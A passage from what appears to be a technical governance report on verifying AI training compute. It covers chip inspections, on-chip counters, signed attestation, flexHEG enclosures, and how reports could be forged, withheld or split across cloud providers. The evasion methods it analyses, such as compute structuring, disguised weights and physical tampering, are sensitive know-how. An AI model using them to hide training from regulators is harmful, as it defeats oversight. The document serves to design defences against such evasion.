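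Forged training records are a more serious problem. Shavit built on proof of learning, a technique for showing that one has trained a model, which other researchers had already found ways to fool. A developer could also pass off one long run as a series of short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the inspectors can check. Another defence is for developers to commit to their training data before they know when the firmware will take a snapshot. Shavit notes that this doesn't obviously extend to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own training data during training. That gap matters much more now that developers spend so much of their compute on reinforcement learning.

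### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip from an illegal run. If they inspect any given chip with probability p, and the run used n chips, the chance that they inspect at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a run on 1,000 chips, each with a 0.3% chance of inspection, this comes to 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%. The larger the run, the smaller the share of chips that inspectors need to check:

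| Chips in the run | Share to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one | Inspections if there are 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 295,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |

Shavit's own formula is a little more complicated, because an inspected chip is useful only if it has saved a snapshot of the run. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of chips will have saved at least one after 30 days, which lowers the 95% in the example to about 94%. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps a developer escape detection, because the inspectors return every month. Shavit found that even a run 100 times as long lowered the chance of detection by less than 5%.

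By Shavit's figures, a regulator would need 771 inspections a year at a company with 100,000 H100s to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. Catching a run of about 10^26 FLOP would take 60. Snapshots from before a run crosses the threshold don't count as proof, so the 90% chance applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold. A regulator that wanted to catch every run above 10^25 FLOP would have to base its inspections on a threshold of half that size and do about twice as many.

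Shavit also estimated that monitoring the whole world for runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The assumed number of chips is probably out of date, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the number of chips.

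Under a reporting mandate, every chip would report, and inspectors would mainly check that the reports are accurate. The same formula applies, with n as the number of chips the operator has tampered with. An operator who had to tamper with all 100,000 chips in a run would almost certainly be caught, but one who needed to tamper with only ten bridging devices would have a 97% chance of escaping detection if inspectors checked 0.3% of the devices.

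### Three ways to count on the chip

Shavit relied on the developer's training record for the count. A regulator that wanted the figures to come from the chips could use their existing counters, add new circuits, or have the chips certify the jobs that operators declare.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset the existing counters, so a developer could return them to zero halfway through a run. A secure meter would have to prevent this and keep its total when the power goes off. Keeping the total is difficult because an H100 at 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and the flash memory that would hold the total wears out with frequent writing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total about once an hour, with a small capacitor to power one last save if the electricity fails.

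A total that can only rise would also make missing reports matter less. If a chip's meter reads 10^21 FLOP higher in June than in May, the chip has done about a month's work at 40% utilisation, even if every report in between went missing. But the regulator wouldn't know which job the chip was working on.

A simpler meter would count clock cycles. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a firmware design by the researcher James Petrie, uses cycles because they are the closest measure of how long a chip has been in use, and time in use is easy to write rules about. A cycle count gives an upper limit on FLOP but does not measure utilisation.

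*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes dedicated circuits for a later design, the small security blocks that Ansari's survey covers. Each block controls an essential function, such as routing data, and stops working when its allowance of operations runs out, until it receives a new signed licence. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Petrie designed this as an off-switch, but it also works as a meter, because whoever issues the licences knows the maximum amount of computation each chip can have done. Petrie suggests that the blocks could later produce a signed log of the computations they allowed.

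An attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks on every chip, but only new chips could have them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, which would take another 4 years to become widespread. Ansari compares Petrie's blocks with the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, in which a single extra processor in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip. This processor could avoid counting the same work twice and would be easier to protect, but an attacker would have to defeat only one target. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies are cooperative, and enclosed processors where the regulator needs more assurance.

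Certificates would give the regulator more than a count. In the procedure that Baker and colleagues outline, the operator attaches a declaration to each job, stating whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. As the job runs, low-level software on the chips and host computers either checks the declaration against the code and data or signs a log for the regulator to check later. Secure boot prevents the operator from replacing this software. During training, for example, the weights should take part in the regular exchanges between all the chips. The chip then issues a signed certificate for the job.

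The regulator also has to know that the operator hasn't deleted any certificates. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could keep a protected count of the certificates they issue, or that each certificate could record the chip-hours it covers, so that a missing one would leave some chip-hours unaccounted for. Chips could also slow down if the regulator doesn't confirm receipt. To deal with grouping, the certificate could list all the chips in the cluster, and each chip could refuse to work with chips that don't run the same software.

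| Method | What the regulator learns | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing counters | Operations, memory use and traffic for each chip | Users can reset them | On the H100 now |
| Petrie's security blocks | Upper limit on each chip's use | Only new chips can have them | Design only |
| Baker and colleagues' certificates | The type of job, the evidence for it and the chips involved | Operators may disguise weights and data | Limited open-source version |

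Certificates come closest to what a regulator wants to know, but they are also the most vulnerable to subtle deception. Baker and colleagues list detecting disguised weights and data as an unsolved problem. For instance, an operator could hide a model's weights in output that looks harmless, so the software has to examine the cluster's internal activity as well as its output.

### Runs split among several providers

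All these methods work best when a run stays in one place, but developers can divide a run, usually through data parallelism. Each group of chips trains a complete copy of the model on different text, and the groups periodically average their changes to the weights. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for dividing a run among cloud companies in this way to stay below a reporting threshold.

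Suppose a developer rents 5,000 H100s from each of 20 companies. In 29 days at 40% utilisation, each company's chips perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, while the whole run reaches 10^26. In practice, slow connections between sites would reduce efficiency somewhat. Even if every chip reported accurately and every company added up its own chips' work correctly, no company would see a run that it had to report. A proposal that Ansari describes, in which cloud companies warn regulators when a customer's chip-hours approach a set share of a threshold, would fail for the same reason.

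Traffic between the sites might reveal the run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests looking at how much data a group of chips sends and to which internet addresses, but notes that this would be difficult unless cloud companies shared information. The signal can also be faint because the groups may synchronise infrequently. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised its groups only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could deliberately lengthen the interval.

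To join up reports from different sites, a regulator would need:

- a single directory of chips that covers every cloud company and private data centre;
- the identity of each customer, including who ultimately owns and controls it, in a form that is the same for every company;
- start and end times from clocks that operators can't change;
- some evidence that the sites worked on the same model.

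The last item is the hardest. Shavit's hashes would almost never match between two sites if the snapshots were taken at random. All the sites hold the same weights immediately after they synchronise, but the weights then drift apart until the next exchange, and the slightest difference produces a completely different hash. The regulator would have to compare the weights themselves, on a trusted cluster, or require the firmware to take a snapshot at each exchange.

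To deal with owners who collude, Shavit proposes sampling the world's chips as if they all belonged to one company. This takes many more inspections and is probably practical only for the largest runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers simpler rules, such as a limit on the total memory of unmonitored clusters or a lower cap on their size. Both would bring more small data centres under supervision. Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text, which is sufficient for serving users but too little for training with other groups.

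A directory linking customers and workloads across companies would be sensitive, since it would show which developers were expanding and where. It would also cover only chips in participating countries. If 40,000 of the 100,000 chips in a 10^26 FLOP run were in a country without a mandate, the regulator would see at most 6 × 10^25 FLOP, even if every report it received was accurate.

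## How a report can be made hard to forge

All these calculations assume that readings reach the regulator unaltered. Today they pass through the driver and a program on the host computer, both of which the operator can change, so a chip running a training job could appear to be idle. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, also gets its readings from a program that customers install on the host, according to Nvidia's introduction to the service. This is good enough for customers who want to find failing hardware, because they have no reason to falsify their own readings.

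How much the weakness matters depends on who might cheat. Rahman and Tajdari consider two cases. In the first, a cloud tenant wants to hide training from the cloud company but controls only its own programs, so the company can still take reliable readings from the host. In the second, the operator wants to hide training from a regulator and controls all the software. The classifier's 98.2% accuracy then means little unless the hardware provides three guarantees:

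- **Protected readings.** The monitor takes the counter values from a place the operator can't alter, such as a protected part of the chip's firmware.
- **An authenticated channel.** The chip signs the readings with a key held in hardware, and each message includes a fresh number so that nobody can replay an old recording.
- **A protected monitor.** Secure boot and attestation cover the monitoring program, the classifier's weights and the code that computes its statistics. Otherwise the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

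### From power-on to the regulator

A chip that met all three conditions would produce a report in five steps.

1. **Secure boot.** On an H100, a small security processor starts early and guards what loads after it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced the sequence by intercepting messages between Nvidia's driver and the chip. The driver passes the security processor the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. The security processor launches this firmware only if it carries Nvidia's signature, so the operator's software delivers the firmware but can't change it. Some devices also refuse any version older than a number in protected memory. This stops an operator from reinstalling a genuine release that has a known flaw.
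2. **Fingerprint.** The chip computes a hash of the firmware it has loaded and stores it where later software can't overwrite it.
3. **Reading.** A monitor within the signed firmware reads the counters inside the chip, so the values never pass through the driver. The GPU System Processor is one candidate for this job. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite a description of it as having full access to everything in the GPU.
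4. **Signing.** The monitor puts the readings into a message with the chip's identity, the firmware fingerprint, a sequence number and a random number that the regulator has recently sent, known as a challenge. The chip then signs the message with a key that never leaves it.
5. **Checking.** The regulator follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key back to the manufacturer and compares the fingerprint with the reference values, which the manufacturer also supplies.

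Nvidia's published designs lack only the reading step. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) concludes that commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use, and tests what timing and memory measurements can reveal instead.

### What the signature covers

The signature can be written as:

σ = Sign(k, H(ID ‖ F ‖ R ‖ n ‖ c))

The chip signs each report by computing σ = Sign(k, H(ID ‖ F ‖ R ‖ n ‖ c)), where k is its secret signing key, H is a hash function and ‖ joins the items end to end. ID is the chip's identity, F the firmware fingerprint, R the readings, n the sequence number and c the regulator's challenge. The regulator holds a matching public key, K, which can check a signature but can't create one. The regulator computes the same hash from the message it received and accepts the report only if Verify(K, H(ID ‖ F ‖ R ‖ n ‖ c), σ) is true. If anyone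 changes a single digit of a reading along the way, the hash changes and the check fails.

Each part blocks a different kind of forgery:

| Part of the report | Forgery it prevents |
|---|---|
| Signature with k | The operator writes a report in software or edits a real one |
| Chip identity, ID | One idle chip reports on behalf of a thousand busy ones |
| Firmware fingerprint, F | The operator runs a monitor that invents readings |
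| Sequence number, n | The operator deletes a report unnoticed or submits the same one twice |
| Challenge, c | The operator records a quiet week and replays it during a training run |
| Certificate for K | The operator invents a chip with its own key |
| Reference values | Altered firmware passes as genuine |

The challenge also shows when the chip signed the report. If the regulator sends a new challenge and receives the answer within ten minutes, the chip must have signed it during those ten minutes, because nobody could have known the random number earlier. Dishonest firmware could still sign old readings with a new challenge, and the regulator relies on the firmware fingerprint to rule that out.

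A valid signature also doesn't show that the sensor was right, because the chip will sign a false value if someone interferes with the sensor. Power is the easiest reading to check against a measurement made outside the chip. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power use with a plug-in meter during 49 workloads. In the 13 that involved no disguise, wall power rose by about 0.97 watts for each extra watt the chip reported. A large, sustained error in reported power should therefore show up on an external meter, although a meter for a whole building could not identify the chip at fault.

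The reports would be small enough to send and store. Nine four-byte readings a second come to about 3 megabytes per chip per day. A cluster of 100,000 chips would send 3.6 megabytes a second, which an ordinary office internet connection can carry, and its reports would take up about 114 terabytes a year. Signing a batch once a minute would add perhaps half a megabyte per chip per day.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a record describing every small program a chip runs would take about 10 kilobytes a second, nearly 300 times as much as the nine readings. For 100,000 chips this would be a gigabyte a second, so the data centre would have to condense the record before sending it.

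### What attestation on Nvidia's chips proves

Nvidia already sells chips that can do much of this. Their attestation is part of confidential computing, a set of features that protect a customer's code and data from whoever runs the machine. Nvidia introduced these features with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept them in Blackwell, which includes the B200. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, only one security processor on the chip can read this key, and the chip signs the attestation report with a second key derived from its built-in identities.

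*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the report on Blackwell chips as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. The chip releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the report passes a check. Fleet Intelligence uses the same technology to check a customer's chips once a day or on demand. An Nvidia server compares each chip's signed evidence with reference files that Nvidia creates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The service can monitor Hopper chips, but it attests only Blackwell and next-generation Vera Rubin chips.

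A pass identifies the chip and shows that it is a genuine Nvidia product whose firmware and configuration match what Nvidia published. This lets a regulator rule out a program pretending to be a chip, but it leaves several other questions open.

Attestation doesn't show that the readings are genuine. In Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the chip signs its attestation evidence, but the program on the host collects the power and utilisation figures separately. Nvidia does not say that the chip signs those figures. An operator could therefore pass the attestation check with real evidence while sending invented readings.

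The firmware fingerprint also doesn't show what the chip is computing, because an H100 runs the same firmware whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. A check at launch or once a day doesn't show which jobs ran between checks.

A matching fingerprint shows that the firmware is Nvidia's, but not that it works as Nvidia describes. Outsiders cannot inspect most of it. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two security processors produces the attestation report, because a talk by Nvidia staff named one and Nvidia's patents named the other. They did not think this mattered for security, since both processors are inside the protected part of the chip. But a regulator would need more than the public documents to judge whether it could rely on a monitor in the same firmware.

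Confidential computing can provide some evidence about workloads if the host's main processor takes part. The processor can run a customer's whole virtual machine in a protected area and attest the software in it. Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are building on this to document how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded first and of another key, which signs the code and data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs could check a developer's account of a declared run. But a developer would not use the system for an undeclared run, so the regulator would also have to account for the chip's remaining hours.

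### When a chip stops reporting

An operator who can't forge a report can still withhold it. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's design is not meant to guarantee availability, and that whoever controls the host can cut off service at will. A regulator therefore needs a rule for missing reports.

Most missed reports will have innocent causes. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about nine times a day. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 54 interruptions a day. A regulator that sent inspectors each time a chip stopped reporting would soon have too few.

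But a general allowance for faults would leave a lot of room for cheating. Suppose the regulator let an operator keep 2% of 100,000 chips silent without explanation. Those 2,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 145 days at 40% utilisation. The pattern of silence would help distinguish this from ordinary faults. Broken chips are scattered around the building and come back when technicians repair or replace them. If 2,000 connected chips stopped reporting in the same week and stayed silent for five months, that would be grounds for a visit.

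Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip should send a frequent "all OK" signal, and that someone should investigate chips that miss their schedule. Sequence numbers would make such an investigation much easier. If the chip numbers every report and the operator has to keep a copy until the regulator confirms receipt, the regulator can distinguish three situations when a chip comes back:

- **The numbers have risen and the operator has the missing reports.** The chip was working but disconnected. Its signatures are still valid, so the regulator has lost time but no data. Reports from this period can't contain fresh challenges, so their exact times depend on a clock that the operator can't reset.
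- **The numbers have risen and reports are missing.** The chip signed reports that the operator lost or discarded. Of the three, this is the strongest evidence of concealment. A month of readings takes up less than 100 megabytes, so a lack of storage space is not a convincing excuse.
- **The numbers continue where they stopped.** The chip signed nothing. It was probably switched off, but the operator may have found a way to run it without the monitor. A secure meter that keeps a lifetime total would help to settle this.

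Some chips will never come back because they are broken, sold or stolen, or because the operator has opened them. An inspector can ask to see a broken chip, but not one that the operator says it has lost. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating company to tamper with only a few devices that it could plausibly report as lost. Regulators would therefore have to compare loss rates between operators.

Some data centres stay offline for security reasons. Their staff could carry reports out on a disk and receive new challenges through a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. Petrie and Aarne propose diodes for delivering operating licences to such sites. Reporting this way would be slower. If the disk came once a month, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s could finish before the regulator learned of it.

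Baker and colleagues suggest making chips slow down whenever the regulator stops confirming their reports. This would give operators a strong reason to keep the connection working, but a fault in the regulator's servers could slow data centres across the country.

### Physical tampering

A protected monitor and a secret key are secure against software attacks, but an operator also has physical possession of the chips, often for years. Physical attacks on trusted hardware have succeeded before. Ansari cites a RAND report's finding that the H100's security features do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack, because Nvidia designed them for customers who share cloud machines.

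Designers can make hardware harder to interfere with (tamper-resistant) or make it show an inspector afterwards that someone has interfered (tamper-evident). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also describes tamper-responsive hardware, which automatically erases its secrets or destroys itself when someone interferes with it.

Which of these is necessary depends on the adversary. Ansari divides adversaries into three classes, and Petrie and Aarne discuss what could deter companies and states:

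| Adversary | Likely approach | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding rules or costs | Mostly software: disguised workloads, or flaws in how the chip checks its firmware | Employees who might report it; fines |
| A well-funded group in a permissive country | Physical attacks on selected chips | Cost and effort for each chip |
| A state | Specialised laboratories, or a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture | Laboratory work on thousands of chips is too expensive; inspections and intelligence agencies |

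Companies can sometimes keep a fraud secret even when many people are involved. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests. A state could assign hundreds of specialists.

Petrie and Aarne also distinguish covert adversaries, who want to avoid detection, from overt ones, who no longer care. An operator willing to break a reporting mandate openly could just stop sending reports, so only operators who fear being caught would bother to forge them. Protection that reveals tampering is effective against them, and Petrie and Aarne conclude that such tamper-evident protection is enough for verification. They think tamper-responsive protection is necessary when the chip has to enforce a limit on future use, because an operator could otherwise disable the limit and accept the consequences.

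Ansari recommends a similar standard, which he compares to nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under it, tampering should cost companies and well-funded groups more than compliance, and tampering by states should leave traces that inspectors can find.

Tamper evidence helps only if someone inspects the chips, and random inspections would probably miss an operator who opened only ten. That may not matter much, because each chip has its own key and a stolen key can forge only that chip's reports. The bigger danger is that an operator studies a few chips and finds a flaw that software can exploit on all the others without breaking their seals. The regulator would then need a way to update the firmware quickly and reject reports from chips still running the old version.

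Simple methods could provide some protection. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material, and note that data centres usually have cameras already. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years and that data centres could use the results within one to three years. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

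### The flexHEG proposal

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, the enclosed-processor design that Ansari compares with Petrie's security blocks. An extra "guarantee processor" would sign statements about the chip's work, so the regulator would not have to rely on the AI chip's own firmware for accurate reports. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that any attempt to open the enclosure should erase the keys and permanently disable the chip. The 2025 version, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, makes disabling the chip optional. A chip that has erased its key can no longer sign statements, so the regulator would notice the tampering when the statements stopped.

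Petrie and Aarne prefer a design in which all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through an interlock, a part that the guarantee processor controls. The interlock encrypts outgoing data for approved recipients, so the guarantee processor has a list of the chips that are working together. The developer's software also declares each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and the guarantee processor checks the chip's work by recalculating a random part of the result. They suggest giving the guarantee processor about as much computing power as one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's capacity.

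This design could count the operations in a whole training run. Chips constantly exchange results, so a simple running total would count some work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip added this to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. To avoid this, each guarantee processor would keep a list with a separate count for every chip that could have influenced the data it holds. It would attach the list to any data it sent, and the recipient would compare it with its own list and keep the higher count for each chip. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

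The count could still miss earlier training if a developer stopped a run, restarted the chips and brought the half-trained weights back in as if they were new data. The guarantee processor could require an auditor to vouch for data from outside, or refuse large amounts of data until they were several months old. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer trying to reach 10^27 FLOP in ten stages would spend more than two years waiting. The delay also makes it harder to pass off one long run as a series of short ones, a problem Shavit raised in 2023.

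Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would give it the best protection and access to data, but would require a new chip. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising option for outside developers is to replace the network card, which carries all traffic between servers. Amazon already uses its own network cards in some of its Nvidia systems. However, NVLink traffic between chips in the same rack does not pass through the card, so the card would have to read the chips' memory to check the work they did together.

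Several engineering questions remain open:

- **Cooling.** A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the sealed enclosure. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. An enclosure around both would need openings for air or pipes for liquid, and each opening is a possible way in.
- **Repairs.** Technicians can't open a sealed enclosure without setting off its alarm or breaking its seal. At the interruption rate of the Llama 3 run, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a problem about every 26 days, although not every problem would need a repair. Designers could include spare chips, but this is harder in systems such as Google's, where chips are connected in a grid and one failure affects the routes between others.
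- **Encryption.** Without dedicated circuits, encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would use about 3% of its computing power, by Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate. Encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its memory would use about 11%.
- **False alarms.** If a sensor fault can destroy a chip, the operator bears the cost of every mistake. This is another reason to prefer tamper-evident designs for reporting.
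- **Strength.** Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest US government rating for physical security, which come from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, but they protect small security modules and not AI chips. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and can't say how much it would cost them per device.

The cost per chip is unknown. Petrie and Aarne aimed to add 1–2% to the cost of a data centre, or up to 5% if the law required the system. The 2024 proposal mentioned a prototype built from standard parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor, but the prototype was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

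They estimated that an outside organisation could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million, a small sum compared with the cost of the data centres that the system would monitor. Their figures for the separate projects add up to more than 50 person-years, not counting the work of combining and testing the parts. Access is the harder requirement, since connecting the system to the chips would be much faster with the manufacturer's help.

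### Readiness and timelines

The most systematic ratings come from Ansari's April 2026 survey. He used a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe how close an invention is to practical use. He rated the most advanced documented version of each mechanism, based on research published from 2022 to 2026, and chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

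| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Classifying workloads when the cloud company and customer cooperate | Deployable now |
| Classifying workloads when someone is disguising them | Near-term |
| Inspecting data centres in person | Deployable now |
| Remote attestation with existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that can resist a state with physical access | Needs research and development |
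| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| flexHEG | Needs research and development |

"Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Needs research and development" means that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

Ansari did not test any of the mechanisms, and a manufacturer may have made progress that it hasn't published. Such ratings can also become outdated quickly. Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether classifiers could detect disguised training, and two months later Rahman and Tajdari published such a test, though only on single machines.

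Ansari cites a timeline for on-chip mechanisms of 18 months to 4 years of development, followed by 4 years of deployment. The timeline comes from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If a manufacturer started work now, deployment would end between mid-2032 and late 2034.

Petrie and Aarne reached a similar range by a different method. They assumed that adding new circuits to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, which they called a rough estimate because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. They also used an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group, which suggested that a chip generation remains useful for developing the most advanced models for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. Adding the two ranges gives 3.7 to 7.9 years.

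The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aarne was an author of both. Both also count from when the manufacturer begins work, and a manufacturer with no legal duty or commercial reason to begin may never do so. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that AI programming tools may make the verification software cheaper to maintain. These tools would do less to shorten the second stage, which depends on how quickly data centres replace their old chips.

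Chips already in use could get a monitor sooner, through a firmware update or an added part. Petrie and Aarne estimated that adding a flexHEG this way would take two to four years if it proved easy to connect to existing hardware. A monitor that only signed the nine readings would be much simpler. Nobody has published an estimate of how long one would take, but it could be added to installed chips, and it would need no new circuits if their existing processors could run it.

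## The steps only the manufacturer can perform

Even a simple monitor that only signed the nine readings would need the manufacturer's signature before a chip would run it. Most other parts of the reporting chain also come from the manufacturer today, though a regulator could replace some of them:

| Part of the chain | What a regulator could do alone | What would fail without the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
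| Firmware signing key | Write a monitor that runs on the host computer | The chip would refuse to run the monitor, and the operator could alter it on the host |
| Source code of the firmware | Study the compiled firmware and its messages to the driver | Outsiders could not confirm what the monitor does in every situation |
| Meaning and accuracy of the counters | Buy chips and compare their readings with its own meters | Undocumented counters would be hard to interpret, and any update could change the others |
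| Certificates that identify each chip | Visit data centres and record each chip's public key | The regulator could not identify a chip it had never inspected |
| Reference values | Record the fingerprint of the firmware on chips it has bought | A new release would look like tampering until the regulator had a copy |
| Attestation service | Run its own server | Very little, as long as certificates and reference values stay up to date |
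| Updates and key revocation | Reject reports from firmware or chips it distrusts | Nobody could repair a flaw, so the rejected chips would stay rejected |
| New circuits | Publish a design or attach a separate device | No chip would contain the circuits |

The attestation service is the easiest to replace. Gu and colleagues describe a program that checks an H100's evidence and contacts Nvidia only to get the reference files and to find out whether Nvidia has revoked any certificates. A regulator could run a program like this on its own servers and keep copies of the files. It would then need Nvidia mainly when new chips or firmware appeared.

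Nvidia's certificates are harder to replace. An H100 proves its identity with a chain of five certificates, ending in a root certificate that Nvidia signs itself. The checking program uses its own copy of the root, so a dishonest driver can't substitute another one. But whoever controls Nvidia's root key can create a valid identity for anything, including a program that imitates an idle chip. That program would pass the regulator's checks, and only a visit to the data centre would reveal that the chip didn't exist.

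### Nvidia's open driver and closed firmware

Nvidia publishes the source code for part of its software. Its Linux driver includes kernel modules, which run inside the operating system and communicate with the chip. According to Nvidia's driver manual, these modules come in an open version, which anyone may modify and rebuild, and a closed version. Blackwell chips and confidential computing work only with the open version.

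Much of the chip's management now happens outside the open modules. Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* explains that the GPU System Processor can take over start-up and management tasks that the driver traditionally performed. The processor's firmware is closed, and Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that Nvidia contributed 62 megabytes of it to Linux in compiled form. The software that programs use to send work to the chip is also closed, and Nvidia requires it to come from the same release as the open modules.

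A regulator could add reporting code to the open modules today, but an operator could remove it just as easily because the licence gives both the same rights. The open modules are more useful for research. Gu and colleagues added code to them to record traffic between the driver and the chip, and decoded 1,588 types of command, but they could not add their own code inside the chip.

Gu and colleagues also read every address in a 16-megabyte window through which the host can reach the H100's control registers, small storage locations that hold the chip's settings and status. About 333,000 of the 4.2 million addresses returned a value other than zero or an error with confidential computing off, and 1,042 still did with it on. Nvidia has not published a list of what the registers do, and the researchers urged it to explain the ones that remain exposed.

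The volunteers who develop Nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia's chips, have had to work without Nvidia's signing key. In September 2014, Nvidia engineer Ritger (2014) told them in *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* that some functions of new chips would work only with firmware Nvidia had signed, and that he expected the number of such functions to grow. In their 2016 *Status Report*, the volunteers wrote that hardware acceleration on the newest generation required Nvidia's firmware, which was available for only one chip, in a $10,000 product. A year later, Larabel (2017) reported in *GeForce GTX 900 Series Re-Clocking Patches Updated By Karol Herbst* that they still had only limited control over clock speeds on an older series because Nvidia had not supplied the signed firmware. The volunteers were skilled developers who had worked on Nvidia's hardware for years, and a regulator's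 own engineers would face the same barrier.

Nvidia could make a monitor easy to turn on. The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes settings on Hopper and Blackwell chips that software can read and change without a firmware update, including the one for confidential computing. A reporting setting could work the same way, but only Nvidia could add it.

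### What the counters measure

The manufacturer also decides what each reading means, and its documentation can be wrong. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and compared some of them with an external power meter. On the A100 and H100, the power sensor covered only 25% of the running time, so a chip's power could change sharply during the other 75% without affecting the reading. One program, run repeatedly on an A100, produced readings from 80 to 200 watts. Nvidia gave the sensor's error as 5 watts, but it was closer to 5%. Some older and cheaper models had no power sensor and estimated their power from the activity of different parts of the chip.

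Updates can change the readings too. Nvidia's monitoring tool offered a single power figure until 2023, when a driver update added separate average and instantaneous readings. A regulator that had set its thresholds using the original figure would have had to work out which new reading matched it. Even the instantaneous reading changes only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025).

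Outside testing can lead to improvements. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports that the 25% finding encouraged the addition of energy counters to NVML.

A regulator could test an operation counter by giving the chip a job of known size. Multiplying two tables of 20,000 by 20,000 numbers takes about 2 × 20,000³, or 1.6 × 10^13, operations. If the chip repeats this 1,000 times, which takes an H100 about 16 seconds at peak speed, the counter should rise by about 1.6 × 10^16. This would catch an inaccurate counter, but not firmware that counts correctly only when it detects a test.

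### Refusal, minimal compliance and hidden non-compliance

If a manufacturer refuses to sign the monitor, the regulator receives no reports from its chips. This is a serious problem, but the regulator knows which chips it can't monitor and can turn to inspections, outside measurements or whatever legal powers it has over the company.

Under minimal compliance, every chip sends a validly signed report on time, but the reports contain little useful information. A manufacturer might report only NVML's processor utilisation, averaged over an hour, which could be close to 100% for both training and busy inference. It might also leave counters undocumented, fix faults slowly or drop support for older chips. It could blame technical limits for all of this, and the regulator would need its own engineers to check. A precise mandate would remedy this. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used nine readings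 a second, so a rule that relied on it would have to specify the readings, the interval and the permitted error.

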